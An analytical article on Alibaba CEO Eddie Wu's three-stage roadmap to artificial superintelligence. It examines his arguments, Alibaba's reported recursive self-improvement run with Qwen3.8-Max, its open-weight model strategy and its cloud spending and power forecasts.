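# Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu's roadmap from AGI to artificial superintelligence

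## Who Eddie Wu is and how Alibaba came to aim at AGI

On 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming, 吴泳铭), chief executive of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba Group, made artificial superintelligence (ASI) the company's goal and described three stages by which he expected AI to reach it. He uses ASI to mean a system that surpasses humans and can improve itself. Before his announcement, the industry had mostly debated artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he uses to mean a system with general cognitive abilities like a human's. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9% during the day, to their highest level since October 2021, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

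### From engineer to chief executive

Wu graduated from the College of Information Engineering at Zhejiang University of Technology in 1996. In 1999 he helped found Alibaba and became its technology director. His later posts, listed in Alibaba's announcement of his promotion (Alibaba, 2023), alternated between technical and commercial roles. He became chief technology officer of the payment service Alipay in December 2004, business director of the advertising arm Alimama in November 2005 and its general manager two years later, then chief technology officer of the shopping site Taobao in September 2008. From October 2011 he ran search, advertising and mobile business for the whole group. Joe Tsai, a co-founder and now chairman, credits him with leading work on the system through which Taobao and its sister site Tmall earn money, and with driving the launch of the Taobao phone app.

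Wu was special assistant to Alibaba's chairman from 2014 to 2019. For most of that time he also chaired Alibaba Health, a listed company. In August 2015 he founded Vision Plus Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in advanced technologies, enterprise services and digital healthcare. He returned to Alibaba's main business in May 2023 as chairman of the Taobao and Tmall Group, and on 10 September 2023 he replaced Daniel Zhang as group chief executive.

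Zhang was supposed to stay on as head of Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power, and take it through a spin-off. On the day of the handover, however, Alibaba (2023) told the Hong Kong stock exchange that Wu would also succeed Zhang at the cloud unit, as "acting" chairman and chief executive, until a separate management team took over. No such team did, and Wu still ran the unit when he gave the superintelligence speech two years later. In December 2023 he also took direct charge of Taobao and Tmall, which, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, put both of the company's main sources of revenue under him. Jiang Fan has since taken over e-commerce. Wu's forecasts of enormous demand for computing power therefore come from the head of a business that sells it, which is a reason to check them, though it doesn't make them wrong.

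Wu also has more standing than most hired managers. According to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), he is one of five people on the committee that administers the Alibaba Partnership, a group of 18 founders and senior managers with the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the board.

### "User first, AI-driven"

Wu took over a company that was "bleeding market share and struggling to revive growth", as the Bloomberg reporter Jane Zhang (2023) wrote in *Alibaba elevates Brooklyn Nets owner Joseph Tsai to chairman*. Much of the lost share had gone to PDD Holdings, a rival in online shopping. Alibaba had also been through what Ding (2025), in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*, calls "years of turmoil" after Jack Ma, its best-known founder, clashed with the Communist Party over the regulation of private business. The company was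 also in the middle of the largest reorganisation in its 24 years. In November 2023, less than three months after Wu started, Ma wrote to staff urging Alibaba to "correct its course", as Huang, Zhang and Zheng (2023) reported in *‘Every great company is born in a winter’*.

On 12 September 2023, his third day as chief executive, Wu wrote to staff that older internet businesses had become similar and their markets were filling up, while AI was emerging as the new engine of growth. Dao Insights' *New Alibaba chief says future of company will be “AI-driven”* quotes the passage. Wu gave the company two priorities, "user first" and "AI-driven", and told staff that operations would change to fit them.

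"User first" meant that every business had to be valuable to its users, and that keeping users mattered even more than winning them. "AI-driven" was a fairly practical idea at this point. Hundreds of millions of people already used Alibaba's apps for shopping, paying and navigating, and Wu wanted to make those services the best proving ground for AI, according to Business Digest's *阿里巴巴新官上任* (2023). He promised more investment in technology-based internet platforms, AI businesses and global commerce networks. TechNode (2023) reported that individual units would get more freedom to make their own decisions. Wu also wanted people born after 1985 to form the core of business management within four years, so that the company would keep what the letter called a "start-up mindset" (quoted in Hall, *New Alibaba Group CEO lays out strategic priorities for staff*).

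Alibaba then acted on some of this. It agreed to sell its stakes in two chains of physical shops, Sun Art and Intime, for a combined total of up to $2.6 billion. According to KrASIA, Alibaba Cloud dropped low-margin projects to focus on AI, investing in start-ups, expanding its own model development and rebuilding its infrastructure. Alibaba had already released Qwen, its family of large language models, in August 2023, a month before Wu took over. (A large language model is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language; current ones can also reason and use tools.) Wu made this work a higher priority for the company. In the 2023 letter, AI is a way for a struggling retailer to grow again, and Wu added AGI to his public case only later.

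### The 2024 Apsara speech

On 19 September 2024, Wu gave the main speech at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual technology conference in Hangzhou. He said the biggest opportunity for generative AI lay in "taking over the digital world and altering the physical world", and that one or two new hit phone apps would be small by comparison. He argued that people in the industry were looking for the rewards of AI in the wrong place. This was a notable change of direction for Wu, who had pushed Taobao onto phones. Alizila, Alibaba's news site, published the English text of the speech in *AliViews* (2024).

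Wu said the internet had created value for thirty years by connecting people with information, goods and services. He argued that generative AI creates value by adding intelligence to the work itself, and that it could create ten or even a hundred times as much value as the mobile internet's connections did. He gave no calculation for that figure, so it is best read as a statement of confidence.

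He was more specific about how software that learned from text could come to affect physical things. Models read and produce *tokens*, small units of data, and Wu called the token a universal language because tokens can represent text, code, images, video or sound. If a computer can turn a recording of a person driving into tokens, a model can learn to drive in roughly the way it learned to write. Wu said engineers had written hundreds of thousands of lines of rules for self-driving cars and still could not cover every situation on the road. Models that learned directly from recordings of human drivers did better, and in his view already drove better than most people. He expected robotics to change next, with factories where large models direct robots to build robots, and two or three robots in each urban household.

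The car example is the best evidence in the speech, because engineers there really had replaced hand-written rules with learning from raw data. But it covers only one industry, and a car has far fewer kinds of movement to master than a household robot. Wu also overstated what AI could already do. He said that within a year models had gone from a high-school level in mathematics to one "comparable to Fields medalists", the winners of the subject's most famous prize. In his speech of September 2025, his example of AI near the top of human performance was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That is a considerably lower level than the one he had said AI had reached a year before. His descriptions of the present therefore deserve more suspicion than his view of where AI is heading, which does not depend on exactly how capable models were in 2024.

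Many people in Chinese AI disagreed with him at the time. According to KrASIA's *Will AI help Alibaba Cloud find its second wind?*, the common view was that the largest opportunities lay in consumer apps on the scale of WeChat or TikTok. Lee Kai-Fu, who founded the AI company 01.AI, had voiced doubts that June about AI in physical machines, because connecting a large model to the physical world brings safety problems and mechanical failures that a chatbot doesn't have. Alibaba itself has also pursued consumer apps. In November 2025 it launched the Qwen app, an "all-in-one personal AI assistant" with links to Taobao, Alipay and its maps and travel services, which looks much like the super-app Wu had played down. The launch doesn't strictly contradict Wu, since he was talking about where the *largest* potential lay.

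Wu also began to make his later case for spending in the speech. He said true AGI would need models with broader knowledge and deeper reasoning, and that staying among the leading developers would cost billions or even tens of billions of dollars. Meanwhile, the price of using Qwen through Alibaba's cloud had fallen by 97% in a year, to as little as RMB 0.5 (about $0.07) per million tokens.

### AGI as the "primary objective"

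Wu made AGI the company's stated goal on 20 February 2025, during a conference call about results for the last quarter of 2024. Alicia Yap, an analyst at Citigroup, had asked how much Alibaba would spend on data centres and how that would affect profits. Before getting to the numbers, Wu explained why the company was investing so aggressively: "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", he said, calling it "our primary objective". His opening remarks, which Alibaba (2025) published separately, covered growth, products and three areas for investment but did not state this goal. Wu spoke in Chinese, so the quoted English is an interpreter's, taken from the transcript in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

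He gave two reasons. The first was that everything people now do with AI, such as writing or searching, became possible because models became more capable, so a company that wants the next set of uses should work on making models more capable and let the uses follow. He admitted that he could not say what those uses would be. He told another analyst that models might one day replace the expertise of engineers and scientists, and that it was not necessarily clear to anybody yet how anyone would earn money from them at that point.

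The second reason is economic and depends on Wu's definition of AGI as AI that can "replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities". About half of the world's GDP consists of pay for mental and physical work, so AGI could significantly influence that half, "or even replace" it. In its own account of the call, Alibaba (2025) quotes him concluding that if AGI arrives, the industry around it "will very likely become the world's largest industry".

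This is a reasonable rough measure of how much is at stake, but it is much too high as an estimate of what anyone could earn by selling AI. Half of GDP is the entire wage bill, while Wu's AGI covers 80% of capabilities. If pay were spread evenly over capabilities (which it surely isn't), the share would be 40% of GDP. The sum also includes physical labour, which requires capable robots as well as models. Most importantly, nobody will pay a machine's owner a human wage for work that a competitor's machine does for a fraction of the price. Most of the gain would then go to whoever buys the AI, and the 97% price cut that Wu had boasted of five months earlier shows how quickly that can happen.

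Wu seems to have seen this difficulty. On the same call he said that the differences between companies' models were narrowing, including between closed models and open-weight ones (Wu says "open source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. His answer was that every model has to run somewhere. If AI is the new electricity, he said, Alibaba's cloud is the grid, and the clearest way to earn money from AI today is to operate the grid. His plan therefore separates the pursuit of AGI from the source of profit, and Alibaba's cloud could make money even if another company reached AGI first.

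In February 2025, Alibaba still earned most of its revenue from businesses other than cloud and AI. Cloud revenue for the quarter was RMB 31.7 billion, compared with RMB 280 billion for the group. Revenue from AI products had more than doubled year on year for six quarters running, but when Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs asked how large it was, Wu repeated the growth rate without giving an amount. He committed to spending more on cloud and AI infrastructure in three years than in the previous ten, a plan that Alibaba put at RMB 380 billion the same month. The shares rose by as much as 11% in New York on the day he made that commitment. Fortune (2025) suggested the AI ambitions as one possible cause, but the company had also just reported good results, and the price rise doesn't show how much each contributed. Ding thought that the turn to AI had helped Alibaba recover from its bad years, but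 called AGI itself "a somewhat hazy goal".

Wu's own use of the term "AGI" is hazy. In February he described AGI as a machine with 80% of human capabilities. By September, in the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he described it as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" whose purpose was to free people from 80% of their routine work. The 80% now referred to routine work instead of human capabilities, so a machine could meet the later standard for routine work and still fall well short of the earlier one. Wu also now treated AGI as seemingly inevitable, and as a beginning, with superintelligence to follow.

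Alibaba's corporate language has changed less than Wu's. In May 2026, eight months after the superintelligence speech, Wu and Tsai wrote to shareholders that the world stood at "a critical inflection point" in the development of AGI, but they did not mention superintelligence. They expected vast numbers of agents, models set up to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, to do a growing share of the work in the digital economy. They also described the chips, cloud services and apps Alibaba would supply for it.

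## The three stages to superintelligence and the case for them

In his keynote of 24 September 2025, Wu described three stages of AI development. In the first, "emergence of intelligence", AI learns from humans. In the second, "autonomous action", it assists them, and in the third, "self-iteration", it surpasses them. He said the industry was in the second stage. Each stage should produce what the next one needs: human writing gives models general ability, that ability lets them act in the world, and acting gives them the data and feedback they need to improve themselves.

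### Learning from humans

The internet made the first stage possible by putting nearly all of humanity's knowledge into digital form over a few decades. Models trained on this text learned to converse, work out what a person wanted and answer questions, and then gradually to reason in several steps. As evidence, Wu says in the English transcript from Geopolitechs that AI went from high-school level to PhD level in about three years. This is the least controversial part of the roadmap, since it describes something that had already happened.

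Wu then made a much bigger claim, that AGI "now appears inevitable". Besides the rising test results, he cited growth in AI use and investment. The number of tokens people use was doubling every two to three months, which works out to a 16- to 64-fold increase over a year. Investors had put more than $400 billion into AI over the previous year, and he expected more than $4 trillion over the next five years.

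Token use is weak evidence for this, because it measures demand for existing models and would also soar if a mediocre model became very cheap. The scale of investment is a better argument, because it funds many rival teams trying different methods, so success doesn't depend on any single method or company. But investors spend partly because they expect AGI, so their spending isn't independent proof that AGI will come, and they could stop. The trends support the claim that AGI is likely if the investment continues. To show that it is inevitable, Wu would have to show that money and computing power can buy whatever today's methods still lack, and he didn't try to.

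### Assisting humans

In the second stage, a person sets the goal and the AI works out the steps, using tools as it goes. Wu compared this with human evolution, which sped up once people made and used tools. A model that can operate software can do any job the software does, and it can also control machines through digital interfaces.

He considered programming even more important. Agents in 2025 mostly handled short, standardised tasks, and he thought their ability to write code would decide whether they could take on long and complicated ones. He argued that an agent that could program by itself would work like a team of engineers, writing and testing whatever the job required, and could "in theory solve infinitely complex problems". That claim goes too far, because many problems are hard for reasons unrelated to software. A drug trial, for example, takes as long as the patients take to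 respond.

His more modest prediction, that better programming would lead to longer tasks, has held up well. Qwen3.7-Max worked alone for 35 hours on code for Alibaba's own chip, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*. Alibaba then reported that the model's successor, Qwen3.8-Max, had spent 16 days building an agent framework from scratch.

The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* describes two other tests of the model. In one, it cut an encryption circuit from 8,298 logic gates to 678 over roughly 500 attempts, though the bloated starting design makes the reduction look more impressive. In the other, it raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.853 over 45 submissions, which put it ahead of 458 of 526 human teams. Most of this evidence comes from Alibaba's own testing. The Decoder made the same point about Qwen3.7-Max,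 whose developers had also written several of the benchmarks.

Wu thinks agents and robots may one day outnumber people. Agents working everywhere would connect AI to most real-world situations and data, and his third stage depends on that connection.

### Surpassing humans

The argument for the third stage has two premises. The first is that AI must learn from raw data about the world, because human summaries reflect human limits. The second is that models will become able to build their own training systems and learn from every interaction. Wu expects that, if both hold, many rounds of action and feedback will produce an early form of superintelligence.

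Wu began the case for raw data by observing that AI had improved fastest in writing, mathematics and programming. People created all the knowledge in these fields and expressed it in text, so a model can read the original material. In most other fields, it gets second-hand accounts. Wu gave the example of the head of a car company planning next year's car from user surveys and internal meetings. He argued that an AI with the same surveys would do no better, but one with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a far better car than those discussions would produce. He compared this to self-driving, his example from 2024, where learning from raw data had replaced hand-written rules.

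The car example is plausible up to a point. Vehicle data could show how people brake, which seats stay empty and which parts wear out early, and few drivers could report all that accurately in a survey. But data from existing cars would show little about whether anyone would pay for a feature that no car has yet, and asking people may be the most direct way to find out.

The self-driving example supports Wu's argument less than he supposed. A system that learns from recordings of human drivers no longer relies on engineers' rules, but it still copies humans. It may drive more consistently than they do, since it never gets tired. To surpass the best human drivers, it also needs a way to tell when a different action would have worked better than the driver's.

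AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind presented in 2017, is a clearer case of a machine going beyond human knowledge. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. It had no raw data about the physical world, only a set of rules that determined who had won. Mathematics and programming are similar, because a computer can often check a proof or run a program. This suggests a different explanation for Wu's observation, which is that AI may have improved fastest in those fields because answers there are easy to check. If so, raw data would help most where it comes with a clear result, and the result for a new car is known only after years of building and selling it.

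The premise about self-learning combines two ideas. The first is that AI takes over the work of AI researchers, which Wu said includes building training infrastructure, improving the flow of data and upgrading the model's design. The second is that a model keeps changing as people use it, so that every interaction "will act as fine-tuning", a small extra round of training. With this kind of training, new lessons can overwrite old ones, and feedback is often ambiguous, since a user who stops asking questions may be satisfied or may have given up. Wu named reinforcement learning (training by reward) and continual learning as the methods, but did not explain how they would deal with these problems.

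Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, was more guarded. According to 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, he said that self-iteration still required solutions for obtaining raw data, for memory that covers images and sound as well as text, and for feedback without human help. Wu's two premises more or less take access to raw data and automatic feedback for granted.

*DeepMind首席战略官称AI资本投入为人类史上最大赌注* (虎嗅, 2026), an anonymous essay, argues that a model can't improve itself without outside information, because processing data can't create new information and a model that trains only on its own output will amplify its errors. The essay cites an Oxford experiment in which a model's output became meaningless after nine generations of such training. The argument doesn't hold in every field, since AlphaGo Zero improved enormously from only the rules of a game. But it is a serious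 objection in fields without such rules, and it makes Wu's two premises fit together better than they first seem to, because he needs raw data partly to give self-learning something new to learn from.

The essay also raises the question of who checks the improvements. If the model grades its own work, there is little reason to trust the grade, and if people do the grading, the process depends on them again. Wu would presumably answer that the improvements can be checked against real-time feedback from the world. That works well for a program that either runs or crashes, but much less well for a business strategy or a theory about ageing.

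Wu also expects progress to accelerate once AI can improve itself, but he doesn't argue for this. It assumes that the gains don't shrink too quickly from one round of improvement to the next. If each round brought half the improvement of the round before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement. AI researchers and investors disagree about which pattern to expect, according to 虎嗅's *RSI递归自进化* (2026). Some think the first company to complete the self-improvement loop will pull irreversibly ahead. Others expect progress to level off until somebody finds a new principle, which they don't think more computing power will provide.

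### When the stages begin and end

In his 2025 keynote, Wu gave no date for AGI or superintelligence and no test for deciding when a stage has begun or ended. He did give a dated forecast for Alibaba's data centres, whose energy use he expected to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032. OpenAI, by contrast, aims to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, 虎嗅 reported. Those targets are vague too, but outsiders can at least find out whether the company missed them.

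Wu's definition of superintelligence makes a test harder to write because the system must both surpass humans and be able to improve itself, and either could happen without the other. A weak model might make small improvements to itself, while a brilliant one might depend entirely on people for its next version. A useful test of the third stage would measure how much of each improvement the model found without people, and whether the improved model was then better at finding the next one.

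On 7 November 2025, just over six weeks after the keynote, Wu described the stages again at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in the same order and with the same three relations to humans. But he now called the second stage the transition towards AGI and said the industry was "at its very beginning". He said superintelligence "remains far in the future". The quotations come from the edited transcript by zhangxinyue (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*. The article's introduction calls AGI "a present reality", a considerably stronger claim than Wu's.

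Wu describes the same course of AI development in both speeches. They don't strictly contradict each other on timing, since a path can be both clear and long, but they leave very different impressions. In September, Wu said the path to superintelligence was "becoming clearer before our eyes" and talked about the burst of progress that would follow. In November, he spent more time on access for elderly and disabled people and on the Chinese government's plan for an AI-based economy by 2035, a goal he was confident the country could reach. The audience may explain some of the difference. The Wuzhen speech is more informative because it places AGI at the end of the second stage and gives at least a rough indication of how long the third will take to arrive.

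### The turn to recursive self-improvement

At the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu named recursive self-improvement as a route to superintelligence. In this process, an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved version does the next round. A model would find its own weaknesses from real feedback, design experiments, build training data and evaluate the results, then repeat, according to 李 (2026), a different reporter with the same surname, in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*. Wu again said the technical path was becoming clearer, as quoted in 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026). 网易's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026) more cautiously says Alibaba is exploring this route.

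Wu was following the rest of the industry here. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) had already described Chinese developers as trying to catch up with the American company Anthropic in self-improving AI. That month Anthropic reported that its agents had spent 800 hours on the open research problem of getting strong performance from a model supervised only by a weaker one. According to 虎嗅, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while human researchers closed 23% in a week.

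Alibaba's evidence comes from Qwen3.8-Max. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Qwen's language models, explained the procedure at the conference, as reported in 锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026). The model read internal test logs and user comments to find its weaknesses. It then set up a process for generating data, made new training examples, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. It tried the data on small models first, and the data that worked was used to train the large Max model. Alibaba says this ran for more than a month and produced 33 effective iterations, about one a day. 李 writes that people had "zero participation" in the process.

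The updated model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number, rose from 40 to 45. In *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), Alibaba credits the rise to both the automated work and "post-training techniques", the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. Alibaba did not say how many of the five points came from each. To find out, it would have to train one version with the model's data and one without, keeping everything else the same.

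If the account is accurate, a model can do a large part of the data work in AI development for weeks without getting stuck. That is an achievement and a step towards what Wu described in 2025. It is less clear that the process was recursive, because Alibaba hasn't said whether an improved Qwen ran each new round or the same model ran all 33. If it was the same model, this was automated research, and the step that is supposed to accelerate progress had not yet happened.

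"Zero participation" also needs qualifying, because people wrote the feedback and presumably chose the goal and decided to release the result. Of the three jobs Wu had expected models to take over, this run covered the training process and the data. Humans apparently still designed the model, since 澎湃新闻 describes Alibaba's Qwen team as continuing its own research on model design.

The raw physical data that Wu had considered essential a year earlier played no obvious part. Test logs and user comments are first-hand evidence of a model's failures, so they loosely fit his premise, but they aren't sensor readings like those in his car example. Alibaba seems to have started, sensibly, with feedback it could collect easily, so the result does not test the claim that raw data about the world takes AI beyond human ability.

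Outsiders can't check much of this yet. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported in August 2026 that Alibaba had not disclosed the model's training data or methods, or published a technical report. The September announcement added the number of iterations and the new score, but didn't describe the method in a way another laboratory could follow. The August article also gives the model's score on the same index as 58, well above both later figures. A change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index would explain the difference, though Alibaba's announcement doesn't mention one. 版面之外's *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, accepts that the run marks a change in how long machines can work alone, but says the results still need more outside verification.

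Two smaller experiments are easier to interpret because each had a simple measure of success. Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to an Alibaba chip it had not encountered before, and raised the amount of work each copy could handle by 96%. It also designed a chip component from a written specification in just over 60 hours, and reduced its area by 42% with no loss of performance. Better chips and software make it cheaper to train and run the next model, which is an indirect form of self-improvement, but they don't by themselves make the model more intelligent.

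Besides self-improvement, Alibaba is pursuing larger models. It is training Qwen 4 and plans to expand Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That would be roughly two to four times the 2.4 trillion in Qwen3.8-Max. Wu said the new models should complete longer and more complex tasks and bring Alibaba closer to superintelligence. Size is a poor measure of that progress, since a model can grow without becoming proportionately more capable. Whether this growth helps depends on the same disputed question of whether progress will level off.

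### Conviction or marketing

The writer Afra argues in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* that the 2025 speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Chinese technologists had tended to treat AI as a practical tool, and Afra describes an AGI "faith gap" in which people used the term constantly without believing in it. Chinese executives had also become wary of grand public visions after Ma's clash with regulators, who halted the listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant in 2020. Wu was a reserved engineer who rarely spoke in public, so his keynote on machines that surpass humans was a real departure. Afra is also hard to impress, admitting in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* to rarely finding Chinese AI companies' visions exciting.

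The newsletter ChinaTalk republished Afra's essay with an introduction that gives a more commercial explanation. ChinaTalk grants that Wu seemed sincere, but points out that investors were rewarding companies that promised enormous gains from AI, and that Alibaba's leaders had "every financial incentive" to tell such a story. In its view, cloud growth and the repeated spending commitment probably explain the shift better than belief does. Alibaba (2025) opened its summary of the conference with infrastructure investment and the expansion of its cloud business. Forrester's *Alibaba Cloud's Path To AI-Native* also concentrates on the cloud products and considers superintelligence a possibly distant goal. A year later, Wu's keynote prominently featured a forecast that machines would do 1,000 times as much thinking as humans. This forecast, reported in Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines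 Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026), is also a forecast of demand for Alibaba's services.

The commercial reading explains the timing and the setting well, but it explains the third stage less well, because agents that work around the clock would fill Alibaba's data centres even if AI never surpassed humans. The month-long Qwen experiment also suggests that the goal of superintelligence influences Alibaba's research as well as Wu's speeches. Wu probably means what he says, but his belief has required little commercial sacrifice so far, since almost everything he would do to reach superintelligence would also help him sell computing power. The two aims compete most directly over chips. Customers already want more computing power than the industry can supply, 澎湃新闻 reports, so every chip that Alibaba reserves for research on self-improvement is one it can't rent out.

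## Why Wu spends heavily and gives models away

In his 2025 keynote, Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system and that the "super AI cloud", a very large network of data centres built around AI chips, would become the next computer. He gives Qwen away because he wants it to be that operating system, and he spends hundreds of billions of renminbi because he wants Alibaba to own one of those clouds.

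### Models as the operating system

An operating system such as Windows stands between people, their programs and the machine. Wu expects large models to take over that position, so that a person says what they want and the model finds the tools and computing power to do it. In the Geopolitechs transcript, he matches the parts of today's computing to their successors:

| Today's computing | Wu's AI-era counterpart |
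|---|---|
| Operating system | Large model |
| Programming language | Natural language |
| Software | Agents |
| Memory | Context, the material a model has in view as it works |
| Bus interfaces, which connect the parts of a PC | MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools and data |
| APIs, through which programs call each other | A2A, a standard for communication between agents |
| Computer | Super AI cloud |

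The economic argument behind this is that programmers are expensive, so companies only write programs that many people will use or a few will pay a lot for. If anyone can get a program by describing it, programs for much smaller needs become worth making. Wu expects the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions.

That part is convincing, but it doesn't require models to replace operating systems, as Wu says they will. An operating system has to behave the same way every time, for example when it stops one program from reading another's files. Models are much less predictable, so they will more plausibly run on top of Windows or Linux and become the part people interact with. Alibaba also doesn't own the connections in Wu's scheme. Anthropic introduced MCP and Google introduced A2A, and both are open standards that any competitor can use.

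### Room for five or six

Wu's case for the super AI cloud starts with the computing power needed if each person has dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock. He thinks supplying it will take millions of processors working together, a great deal of energy, and a company that can design chips, networks and models to fit each other. He believes only five or six platforms in the world may manage this, which is also an argument for spending now, before competitors establish themselves.

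High fixed costs do tend to leave a market with few suppliers, and Alibaba starts from a good position. Alibaba (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of 38.1% for its share of China's AI cloud market in 2025. But the argument is stronger for training the largest models than for running them. Training needs one enormous cluster, while a smaller company with a few racks of chips can run a finished model for its customers. Open-weight models make that easier, because the smaller company doesn't have to develop a model first. Wu's two predictions therefore conflict to some extent, because the good models Alibaba gives away help the small clouds he expects to disappear.

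### Qwen as the "Android" of AI

Wu said Alibaba had made Qwen open so that it could become the "Android" of the AI era, a reference to the phone software that Google gives to manufacturers. He argued that open models would create more value and be put to more uses than closed ones. A developer can try Qwen for free and build a product on it. When the product eventually needs a lot of computing power, Alibaba can earn money by renting out machines that its engineers have tuned for Qwen.

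The size of the best models helps this strategy, because most people who download Qwen3.8-Max for free will have to rent a computer to run it. Even compressed to four bits each, its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 1,200 gigabytes, while Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 chip has 144 gigabytes of memory. It would take nine of these chips to hold the model, and running it requires additional memory.

Companies that use Qwen don't have to run it on Alibaba's cloud, however, so the comparison with Android fails here. Phone makers can use the basic Android software without Google, but outside China most of their customers expect Google's app store and services, and Google sets conditions for including them. A company that runs Qwen on Amazon's cloud or its own servers owes Alibaba nothing and may not need any of its other services. Leaving Android is also hard for developers, who have to rewrite much of an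 app to run it on an iPhone. Wu's claim that natural language is the new programming language suggests that switching AI models will be easier, because most instructions written for Qwen would also work, with some adjustment, on a competitor's model.

Wu expected models to run on all kinds of devices and cooperate with the cloud. He called today's practice of sending every request to a distant model a "primitive stage", like the age when many terminals shared one mainframe. This raises a further difficulty, because Alibaba's cloud business earns nothing from a request that a phone can answer by itself. Alibaba makes money from open models mainly when they are too large for the customer's own hardware.

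### Which models Alibaba has released

In September 2025, Wu said Alibaba had released more than 300 models, which developers had downloaded over 600 million times and adapted into more than 170,000 others. Alibaba gives nearly the same totals but counts downloads of Wan, its family of video and image models, along with those of Qwen. The adapted models are better evidence of use than the downloads, since one developer can download the same model many times, but adapting it takes some effort. The strategy depends on developers becoming paying cloud customers, and neither count measures how many did.

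Alibaba was less open with its best models. It sold Qwen2.5-Max, launched in January 2025, only as a service, though that April it released the weights of the largest model in the original Qwen3 series. Qwen3-Max, its strongest version when Wu promised an open operating system in the "Android" speech, launched the same day as a closed model. The introduction to the Geopolitechs transcript calls it Alibaba's most powerful "open-source" model, but tells readers to use it through Alibaba's cloud or chat site. Alibaba's own summary doesn't call it open and directs businesses to its paid platform. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen3.7-Max without mentioning any release of weights.

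Alibaba broke with this pattern in August 2026 by releasing the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. It launched Qwen4-Max the following month. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) gives the newer model's size, again 2.4 trillion main parameters, but doesn't mention whether anyone can download it. "Android" fairly describes the Qwen family as a whole, but one clear release of a flagship's weights is too little to establish a policy for the flagships.

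### What Alibaba has spent

In August 2025, six months after Alibaba announced its three-year, RMB 380 billion plan, Wu told analysts that the company had invested RMB 38.6 billion in the June quarter and more than RMB 100 billion in AI infrastructure and product development over four quarters (李, 2025, *吴泳铭:投入建设AI+云科技平台和大消费平台,阿里未来三年再创业*). Alibaba reported capital expenditure on AI and cloud of about RMB 120 billion over the four quarters to the end of September. At the September conference, Wu said Alibaba would invest more on top of the RMB 380 billion, but gave no new total.

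The latest figures come from Alibaba's results of 19 November 2026, as detailed in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). All amounts below are in billions of renminbi.

| Quarter ending | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue (growth on year) | AI product revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 | −18.8 | 33.4 (26%) | over 20% of external cloud revenue |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | −44.7 | 48.4 (45%) | 12.4 |
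| September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 | 61.0 (53%) | 17.9 |

The original plan averaged about RMB 32 billion a quarter. Alibaba spent an average of RMB 59 billion in each of the last two quarters, nearly twice as much, although this figure covers the whole group. Alibaba attributes part of the increase to higher prices for chip components. It also bought more ordinary processors, because agents that operate software need them as well as AI chips.

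AI product revenue rose by 45% in one quarter and now makes up 29% of cloud revenue. In May, Wu forecast that AI products would overtake conventional cloud computing as the cloud unit's largest source of revenue within about a year, and that now looks quite achievable.

Profit is a harder test of Alibaba's strategy of giving models away and earning money from the cloud. In the September 2026 quarter, the cloud and chip business made RMB 8.8 billion by Alibaba's adjusted measure, while the division that develops Qwen and runs its apps lost RMB 10.5 billion. Together they lost RMB 1.7 billion, so online shopping still pays for the AI. But the combined loss was down from RMB 8.2 billion the previous quarter. Part of the loss also comes from answering Qwen app users' questions, an expense Alibaba takes on to win consumers and could avoid while still releasing models.

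### Forecasts of power and thinking

In 2025 Wu forecast that energy use in Alibaba's data centres would rise tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year. In September 2026 he set a new target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors.

The two targets may be much the same plan in different units. A contributed article in 钛媒体, *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, cites estimates from Goldman Sachs and others that Alibaba's cloud now has 4 to 6 gigawatts. Growing from the midpoint, 5 gigawatts, to 20 in six years also requires growth of about 26% a year. Alibaba would still have less capacity than Microsoft, which reportedly plans 38 gigawatts by the same date. Data centres don't always run at full power, so energy use and capacity aren't identical, but the 2026 target gives little reason to think that Wu had become much more ambitious.

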